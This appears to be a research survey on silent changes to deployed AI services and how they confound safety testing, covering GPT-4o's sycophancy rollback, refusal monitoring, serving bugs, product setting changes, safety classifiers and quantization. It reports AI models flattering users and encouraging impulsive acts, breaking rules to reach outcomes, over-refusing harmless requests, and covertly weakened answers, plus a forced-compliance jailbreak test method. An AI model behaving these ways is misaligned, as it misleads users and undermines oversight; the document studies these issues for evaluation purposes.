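OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one update to ChatGPT in unusual detail. GPT-4o had already received several major updates in ChatGPT since its launch in May 2024. OpenAI began rolling out another on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day, without changing the model's name. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI reversed the update within days because of this behaviour.

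OpenAI trains a chat model partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

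The update went through several kinds of review before launch:

- Automated tests of maths, coding, chat quality and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy.

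OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial could hardly have caught the fault, because it relied partly on users' ratings, which had probably helped to cause it.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effects. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who tested "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT over those days could have reached the old weights, the new weights, or the new weights with a revised system prompt, all under one name. OpenAI's account concerns ChatGPT and doesn't report any change to dated API snapshots. It also includes no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became, so outsiders can't compare the size of this change with those Chen and colleagues measured.

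OpenAI admitted that it had expected the update to be subtle, had not announced it proactively, and had put too little information in the release notes. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the evidence was qualitative, and to offer some updates to volunteers first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

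*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that sell access to their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to trace an API response to the evaluation of the exact version that produced it. Only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence.

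### Repeated tests of refusals

Comparing two snapshots can't show when a change happened or whether behaviour varied in between; that requires repeated testing. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, though it studied elections rather than safety.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, the most detailed repeated test of refusals, which ran in the summer of 2025. The test used fixed revisions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, so the text couldn't change. Every two weeks, the system prompted GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and later GPT-5 to repeat each page, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained an error code or one of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry,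 but".

GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of pages on average and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The paper reporting these rates treats them as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. But page length was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals, against 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without these cases, the rates are about 1.2% and 1.1%. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, since GPT-4.1 also repeated hundreds of longer articles without refusing. Still, most of the gap may come from how the models handle long copying tasks, with little connection to sensitive subjects.

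The study also found sudden changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion pages rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards. The study notes that these changes coincided with news about Gaza and a Texas bill on abortion medication, but calls any link speculative.

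These percentages are based on only about ten pages per topic, so the rise for Israel amounts to roughly four more refusals, and GPT-5's rise for abortion came from two pages. The system also sent each page only once per round. To check how much chance affected the results, Dai and colleagues sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" every time, and it never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular monitoring had recorded that page as accepted.

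The repeats show that GPT-4.1 was often refusing these pages by September. They can't show that this had started recently, because nobody ran the same 100 repeats in July. The authors conclude that refusals on abortion likely increased, which is reasonable but not firmly established. For the Israel result, the steady GPT-4.1 logprobs that Chauvin and colleagues recorded over two weeks in August 2025 are some evidence against a rise in refusals. However, any rise may have happened outside those two weeks, and a filter outside the model could change refusals without affecting the logprobs.

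A smaller study, *Large language models for tympanostomy patient education*, tested chatbot advice about ear-tube surgery from August 1 to October 11, 2025, and found a possible decline in ChatGPT 4o while the model name stayed the same. Its agreement with clinical guidelines fell by about 5.8 points, while two Google systems showed no significant trend. The p-value for ChatGPT was 0.024, which is weak evidence given that the study tested three systems for a trend.

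### Safety from one release to the next

Other studies compare successive releases on the same safety test, and newer versions often do worse. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product lines on the same 40 scenarios, which test whether an AI agent breaks a rule to achieve a result. GPT's violation rate rose from 6.3% for version 5.1 to 21.2% for version 5.5, and Grok's rose from 40.0% for version 4.1 to 62.8% for version 4.20. Sampling error would not explain either increase. Gemini Pro's rate fell from 55.6% to 43.8%, but that change could be due to chance, as could the changes for Claude Opus, Kimi and two Qwen models.

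The direction of change can reverse within months. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often models, including three releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro, try to persuade people of harmful things. The May 2025 release did so at a very high rate on extreme topics, contrary to Google's policy, while the June release did so far less often than either earlier release. Google redirected developers who requested older model names to these same releases. A safety result for "Gemini 2.5 Pro" from that spring could therefore be seriously misleading by August.

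Some older OpenAI models also regressed between versions. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested models on ordinary tasks, such as translation, that involved harmful text. The January 2024 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the April 2024 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo were both more likely to process such text than the versions before them. The earlier GPT-4 Turbo version was `gpt-4-turbo-preview`, an undated name that doesn't identify which snapshot was the baseline.

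*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases in two phases and found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors. Fewer refusals don't always mean more harm, but the paper's harm scale puts refusals in the lowest category, so a model can score well just by refusing often. The paper therefore recommends reporting refusals separately from the harmfulness of the answers a model gives.

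Tests with prepared prompts may also miss what happens to real users. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rated 14,420 health conversations from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, each handled by a single ChatGPT model. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were nearly indistinguishable. The smaller GPT-5-mini did clearly worse, with 30.1% to 40.6% of its conversations rated high-risk, depending on the country, compared with 19.0% to 24.3% for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 had lower rates than GPT-5 in India (13.8%) and Nigeria (10.0%), but not in Brazil (29.7%) or Pakistan (23.7%).

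People may ask different questions at different times, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the model. The study partly addresses this by comparing conversations from 240 users who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions. The share of their conversations flagged as risky was 19.0% with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1. These users may still have asked the two models different questions.

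The main evidence for stability comes from open-weight models. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour varied less within a model family than between families. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of unnecessary refusals rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%, and the rate of unsafe output stayed below 0.12%. It concludes that one snapshot is reasonably representative of models with the same kind of safety training. That may hold for this test, which uses ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about demographic groups. But it is a poor guide to GPT's performance on agent tasks, where the violation rate more than tripled between two versions of the same family.

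## Routing, safeguards, settings and faults in closed services

In a closed service, the operator can change the load balancing, token-selection code, system prompts or safety classifiers without changing the model's weights or name. Most of the detailed evidence of the effects of such changes comes from Anthropic, which published accounts of two series of faults and later had to explain a safeguard it had designed to be invisible. Other companies may have had similar problems and said less about them.

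### Three faults in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late August. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on September 17, 2025, traced the problem to three bugs in the software used to serve the models. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and sells access through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The bugs affected some of these channels much more than others.

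One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing some servers to run Sonnet 4 with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. From August 5, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went there. Anthropic doesn't explain why the long-context servers handled short requests badly, or how much worse the answers were.

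The routing was also "sticky": after one request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. In a test of long conversations, a fault like this would spoil a few conversations almost entirely rather than add a little noise to all of them.

Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. The 16% appears to refer to Anthropic's own API. If so, a tester who sent 1,000 unconnected questions there in the worst hour would have had about 160 answered by the wrong servers. A tester on Bedrock at its peak would have had about 2, and both would have reported their results as Claude Sonnet 4's.

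Another bug began on August 25, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers that occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question could contain a Thai word, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, but only on Anthropic's own API.

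The remaining bug was in the step that draws the next token. Claude normally draws from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The models computed these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, switched some operations to 32-bit numbers to save time. Two operations could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token could be left out of the draw.

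Anthropic had noticed the symptom at temperature zero in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault. The software used a shortcut to find the likeliest tokens quickly, and at certain batch sizes the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and the fault changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and suspects it also affected Opus 3. It couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too.

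The repair also changed the service slightly, because Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method that can include or exclude different tokens close to the threshold. Anthropic said a few users might benefit from adjusting `top_p`. Tests from July 2025 and October may therefore have used slightly different sampling code, even though neither took place during the faulty weeks.

### Why Anthropic's own tests missed the faults

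Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests before each change and tried it on a small group first. These checks didn't pick up the problems users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so one made partway through a task may not affect the result. It also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can lower a benchmark score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if it ruins every answer it affects. On a 500-question test that a model usually gets 80% right, the standard error from sampling alone is about 1.8 points, so a single run would almost certainly miss the fault. Among millions of users, the same fault would still produce thousands of bad answers and many complaints.

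Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. The three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish a working set-up from a broken one, and promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Outside trackers attempt similar checks with daily requests.

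### Settings and prompts in Claude Code

People often use a model through a product that adds its own settings and instructions. In spring 2026 users again complained that Claude had got worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that several power users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes to the product.

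| Change | In force in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write briefly | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The effort setting controls how long a model reasons before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence on most tasks but much shorter waits. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog inside the program, so this was not a silent update. Most users kept the new default, though, and many then felt that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff and reversed it.

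A bug made Claude Code repeatedly delete the model's earlier reasoning. The program normally sends this reasoning with each new message so that the model has a record of why it made earlier edits. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour by clearing the old reasoning once, but the program cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of this record, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' allowances faster, because the servers could no longer reuse stored work from earlier turns.

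This bug got past human and automated code reviews and several layers of testing, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Most benchmarks would have missed it too, since they run each task from start to finish without an hour's pause.

The instruction to write briefly, added to the system prompt, told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and reran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no other figure for lost quality in this episode. The 3% figure comes from a single unnamed evaluation, has no margin of error and covers only the brevity instruction, so it doesn't measure the overall decline that users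 complained about.

Anthropic says that none of this affected its API. Researchers who called the API directly had to set the effort level and write the system prompt themselves, so Opus 4.6 stayed the same for them while it changed six times in seven weeks in Claude Code, counting the reversals. But the faults also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The changes could therefore have affected a study that tested an agent built with this toolkit, even if the study never used Claude Code.

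System prompts can also make the same weights safer in one place than in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the new model had got worse in some respects at responding to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat website, and plans to address it through training in later models. A developer who uses the API without an equivalent prompt may get the weaker behaviour, which a test on the website would not reveal.

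Changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025 had more extreme effects. In February, the prompt included a new instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. In July, it posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. A safety test of the same weights through an API, without the altered prompts, could have missed all three problems.

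### Denials and a lawsuit

Like OpenAI in 2023, Anthropic has denied making its models worse to save resources. In the 2025 postmortem, it said it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and in April 2026 it said it never intentionally degrades its models.

These denials are narrower than they may sound. Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort in Claude Code, accepting slightly worse answers in return for speed and lower use of customers' allowances. That is consistent with the denial only if "model" means the weights and servers rather than the product people pay for. The shortcut for finding likely tokens was also a way to save computing time, although Anthropic didn't expect it to affect quality. Neither case shows that Anthropic secretly gave people worse answers at busy times. But outsiders can only measure repeatedly whether quality changed,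 and can't verify Anthropic's intentions.

The complaints of 2026 also led to a lawsuit. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service*, reported for the legal news service Law360 on July 27 that a subscriber had filed a proposed class action on behalf of many customers in a federal court in California. The subscriber alleges that Anthropic reduced customers' access to Claude, made technical decisions that degraded its quality, and owes them compensation for the lost service.

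*Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, gives more detail about what appears to be the same case. It names the plaintiff as Isabelo Pascual and describes the proposed class as people who subscribed directly between March 4 and May 6. The complaint relies partly on the Claude Code problems that Anthropic had already acknowledged. It also objects to a March 26 change that made customers use up their five-hour allowances faster at peak times on weekdays. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning began the same day and may also have used up allowances, so customers would have had trouble telling the two apart.

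These are allegations, and those about quality seem to add little evidence to Anthropic's own account. Another customer's suit, *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), accuses Anthropic of misleading marketing about how much usage Claude Max subscribers get. That has no direct bearing on whether the model's answers got worse.

### Claude Fable 5 and its visible fallback

Safeguards can change which model answers. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights under two names. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of trusted partners, while Fable 5 went on general sale with additional classifiers. The classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). In its launch post, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model, would answer such requests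 instead of Fable 5, and that users would see a notice each time.

Anthropic made the classifiers strict so that it could release the model sooner. It expected them to catch some harmless requests, and it temporarily sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Even so, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. Anthropic said that in the remaining sessions, Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5.

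Under this arrangement, the same weights can produce three quite different results in a test of hacking skills, depending on how the tester accesses them.

| Tester's access | What answers a flagged request | Anthropic's results on cyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The new model | Far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development |
| Fable 5 with fallback | Opus 4.8 | Similar to Opus 4.8 |
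| Fable 5 with blocking | Nothing, because the classifier stops the request | No progress on the tasks |

### The safeguard that Anthropic meant to hide

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, against requests to help develop frontier language models. It covered work such as building pipelines for the first stage of training, setting up training across many machines and designing AI chips. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduced the original wording of the system card. Fable 5 would not fall back to another model in these cases, and the user would receive no notice. Anthropic would instead make the answers less effective, and it listed three possible methods:

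- It could modify the prompt before the model read it.
- It could use steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a particular direction.
- It could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights to change how the model behaves.

Under the third method, a flagged request would reach a model with partly different weights, although the name in the response would stay the same. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The original text, which Zvi also quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, added that Claude would still respond helpfully and that the interventions should have little other effect on its behaviour.

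Anthropic said it added the safeguard because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban alone does little to stop people who are willing to break it. Anthropic said it hid the safeguard so that it could release it sooner. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so the company has to make it robust before release, which takes time. Anthropic argued that it could target an invisible one more narrowly, with very few false positives.

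A weakness of that argument is that users wrongly flagged by an invisible safeguard can't report the error, because they don't know that anything happened. A wrong or weak answer about chip design looks like an ordinary model failure. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the promised low rate of false positives.

Critics mostly accepted that Anthropic could restrict what the model would do, but objected to the secrecy. Willison said he was "not at all keen" on a model that silently corrupted its replies to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the visible cyber and biology filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and the hidden limits the damaging part. Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons, whether safety or competition, not to want others to build frontier models with Fable,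 but he called the hidden limits a serious mistake.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic telling WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologizing. Flagged requests about frontier model development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as cyber and biology requests did. Anthropic also revised the system card on June 11 and recorded the change in its changelog. Willison welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusal entirely.

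The hidden version could have misled safety researchers in particular, because one danger they test for is a model that can greatly accelerate AI research. An outside team that gave Fable 5 realistic tasks in training large models could have triggered the safeguard on many of those tasks and concluded that the model was weaker than it was. Although the safeguard affected a low share of traffic overall, it targeted exactly the kind of requests this team would have sent.

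### What an API caller sees now

The revised *System Card* gives rules for Fable 5 that vary by how the model is accessed. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, a flagged request goes automatically to the most recent Opus model, and the user is told which model answered. Some other Claude interfaces do the same, with no option to turn off the rerouting, and record an event in the session.

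By default, the API blocks a flagged request and returns a reason for the refusal, including a category. Developers can write software to retry the request elsewhere, or have Anthropic's servers pass flagged requests to a chosen fallback model. When the servers switch models, the response object records it. Testers can then separate Fable's answers from the fallback's, but only if their software saves the whole response and not just the text.

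"The most recent Opus model" works like an alias, which meant Opus 4.8 in June 2026 and would mean a newer model after the next Opus release. Anthropic can also change what the classifiers catch, and at launch it promised to reduce false positives. When it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic said the safeguards were designed to block the same potentially risky exchanges as before but would now allow people to search for software vulnerabilities. If a tester finds that 5.1 refuses fewer security questions than 5, the classifiers may account for some or all of the difference.

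OpenAI also routes some conversations by subject. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Someone who selected GPT-4o in ChatGPT to test how it responds to suicidal users could therefore have graded a different model's responses.

### Whose refusal does a safety test count?

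These safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions in everyday traffic, but safety testers encounter them far more often because their prompts are supposed to look dangerous. The classifiers might flag nearly every prompt in a test set of requests to write malware or plan a cyberattack.

Suppose a team sends 100 such requests to Fable 5 through the API with the default settings, and the classifier blocks all of them. The team records a refusal rate of 100%, although Fable 5 answered none of the requests. If the team switches on the fallback, Opus 4.8 answers all 100. The refusal rate then measures Opus 4.8's behavior, and could be higher or lower than Fable 5's would have been. Neither result shows what Anthropic's training taught Fable 5 to do with harmful requests.

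The same problem affects tests of resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques. Anthropic correctly presents this as evidence about its safeguards, since the test can't show that the weights had become harder to misuse.

The combined result is the right one for some purposes. A school or company that wants to know what its users can get out of Fable 5 should test the whole service, with the classifiers on. The weights matter more for predicting what would happen if an attacker got past the classifiers or stole the model, or for comparing how well different developers' safety training works. Anthropic can test the model without its safeguards, but most outside researchers can't.

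Tests that cover many subjects are especially hard to interpret. A typical set might mix questions about hacking, pathogens, self-harm and fraud. With the fallback on, Opus 4.8 would answer many of the hacking and pathogen questions, and Fable 5 would answer most of the rest. The overall refusal rate would then average the two models' rates, weighted by how many prompts of each kind the test includes. Tests of excessive caution have the same flaw, because Fable 5's classifiers also catch harmless biology questions. To separate the two models, a study has to record any block or fallback for each prompt.

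## Number precision and inference software

Outsiders mostly learn about faults in a closed service from the company that runs it. With open-weight models, researchers can run controlled experiments by keeping the weights fixed and changing one other part of the served model at a time, such as the number precision or the inference engine.

### How quantization works

Developers usually publish weights in a 16-bit format. At two bytes each, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, more than many GPUs can hold on their own. At 4 bits each, they take up about a quarter of that, so a host needs fewer GPUs.

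| Format | Bits | What it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | Floating-point numbers with a very wide range and two to three significant digits |
| FP16 | 16 | Floating-point numbers with a narrower range and about three significant digits |
| FP8 | 8 | Floating-point numbers, in one version with finer steps (E4M3) and one with a wider range (E5M2) |
| INT8 | 8 | 256 evenly spaced values |
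| INT4 | 4 | 16 evenly spaced values |

To convert a group of weights to INT4, the software chooses a scale $s$, divides each weight $w$ by it and rounds to an integer $q$ between −8 and 7. When the model needs the weight, the engine multiplies the integer by the scale again:

$$q = \mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad \hat{w} = s \cdot q$$

Suppose a group contains the weights 0.12, −0.47, 0.91 and −1.40. Dividing by a scale of 0.2 turns the weight with the largest magnitude, −1.40, into −7, which just fits.

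| Original weight | Divided by 0.2 | Stored integer | Weight the model uses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.08 |
| −0.47 | −2.35 | −2 | −0.4 | +0.07 |
| 0.91 | 4.55 | 5 | 1.0 | +0.09 |
| −1.40 | −7 | −7 | −1.4 | 0 |

No error here can exceed 0.1, half the scale. But one unusually large weight can make the rest of its group much less accurate. If the group also contained a weight of 7.0, the scale would have to be 1.0, and the other four weights would become 0, 0, 1 and −1. With smaller groups, a large weight affects fewer others, but more scales are needed, and they take up memory. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), the default "4-bit" format uses groups of 64 weights and takes 4.5 bits per weight in total, compared with 5 for groups of 32.

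The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest available value. Two popular alternatives, AWQ and GPTQ, run sample text through the model to choose values that change its output less. The engine llama.cpp has its own file format, GGUF, which comes in versions such as Q8_0 and Q4_K_M. The digit after the Q gives the approximate number of bits per weight.

A provider can quantize the activations and the key-value cache as well as the weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model calculates for each token. The key-value cache stores some of these numbers for every earlier token, so that the engine doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. In long conversations, the cache can take up more memory than the weights. A provider can quantize the cache without quantizing the weights, so an accurate label of "BF16 weights" doesn't rule out an 8-bit cache.

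### Models trained for INT4 and models converted to it

Most studies of quantization and safety look at post-training quantization, in which someone, often not the developer, rounds the numbers in a finished model without further training.

A developer can instead plan for low precision during training. In quantization-aware training, the software rounds the weights each time the model processes an example, then uses the rounded model's error to adjust a more precise copy of the weights. Over many steps, this produces weights that work well after rounding. If the developer releases the result in INT4, an INT4 endpoint serves the version that the developer tuned and presumably tested. An INT4 copy converted from a higher-precision release only approximates the model that the developer tested.

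Results for converted models therefore don't carry over to models trained for INT4, which Kaya's study explicitly excludes. Training during quantization is also risky because the training data can change the model's behaviour. *Q-resafe* (2025) tests quantization with and without such fine-tuning. Its fine-tuning data include ordinary task examples, ten examples that teach obedience without explicitly toxic content, and harmful requests with harmful answers.

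### How a rounding error changes an answer

Suppose that after a harmful prompt, a model's logit for "Sorry" is 0.05 higher than its logit for "Sure", and no other first word is likely. Quantization then shifts the gap by 0.1, so that "Sure" leads by 0.05. With greedy decoding, the original model refuses every time and the quantized model complies every time. At temperature 1, the probability of a refusal falls only from about 51% to 49%. If "Sorry" had started with a lead of 3, the same shift would have lowered its probability from 95.3% to 94.8%, and the model would still have refused under greedy decoding.

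A prompt whose output flips at temperature zero may reveal very little change in the model. The number of flips in a test also depends on how many of its prompts are close calls. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measured this in a small encoder, a model that makes a single decision about each input instead of writing text. Rounding to 8 bits changed roughly 0.5% of its decisions, compared with about 5% at 4 bits and 15% at 3 bits, and the flips were concentrated among decisions with small margins. Only 4% of the items that resembled the encoder's own kind of data had a margin below one, compared with 59% of the items in public test sets, which explained much of why the same rounding changed more decisions on the public sets. Jailbreak prompts probably resemble the public sets in this respect, since people write them to push a model towards the boundary between refusing and complying.

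Chat models show the same instability. Kaya gave three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters 562 harmful requests and started each reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, which weakens refusals and creates many borderline cases. An 8-bit copy of each model produced different text from the original on 65% to 93% of the requests, although rerunning the original on a sample of them reproduced its text exactly. A separate model judged whether each reply gave the user what they had asked for, and its verdict changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of the requests. These changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, which is consistent with no change.

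### Eight bits and four bits

Other studies find little effect from 8-bit weights. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ copies of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In the four Q8_0 (8-bit) copies, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.6 points. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B fulfilled 14.7% of unsafe requests in BF16 and 13.3% in INT8, a difference of four requests out of 300.

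Studies disagree about the effects of 4-bit quantization. In Kadadekar's tests, Q4_K_M changed refusal rates by at most 2.7 points, but refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points in 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. Llama 3.2 1B's rate fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. The text quality scores of all seven copies stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved, so a company that checked only quality could have approved them.

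The quality score of the two Llama 3.2 1B copies rose by more than 8 points, which is odd because rounding a model shouldn't make its writing much better. Either the score is a poor measure of quality, or something besides the precision differed between the copies and their baseline. The size of the losses also depends on which judge labels the refusals. By the main judge model's labels, no GPTQ copy changed by more than 51 points and no AWQ copy by more than 57, though changes that large are still far too big to be due to chance.

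Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reach a much more reassuring conclusion. They tested nine models in FP16, INT8 (with GPTQ) and INT4 (with AWQ) at six temperatures, and a panel of six models judged the roughly 322,000 responses. INT4 left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safeguards at the start. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature mattered more for the stability of individual decisions. In vulnerable models, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Combining low precision with high temperature did not generally do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

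### Why studies of 4-bit models disagree

Kaya found that running models at 4 bits had opposite effects in two tests. With the forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. With ordinary jailbreak prompts and no forced start, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. Neither model changed significantly in the other test, and the third model, Qwen3-4B, didn't change significantly in either.

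The size of the Qwen2.5-3B effect is uncertain. When Kaya labelled a sample of the replies by hand, the estimated increase was 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4) instead of 6.2. The 128-token limit cut off many replies just as the model was starting to comply, and Kaya counted these as harmful more often than the judge model did. The 4-bit Llama's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not simply become safer.

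Quantization adds a small rounding error to each weight. To find out why the models moved in different directions, Kaya made artificial errors by shuffling the real ones among the weights or replacing them with random noise of the same size. If any errors of that size would weaken Qwen's refusals, the artificial errors should weaken them too.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
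|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Real error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

(The figures are changes in the rate of compliance, in percentage points.)

The shuffled and random errors had almost no effect on average, while reversing the real error seemed to reverse its effect. The direction of each shift therefore depended on the specific pattern of rounding errors. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because the three shuffled versions alone averaged about half the real shift.

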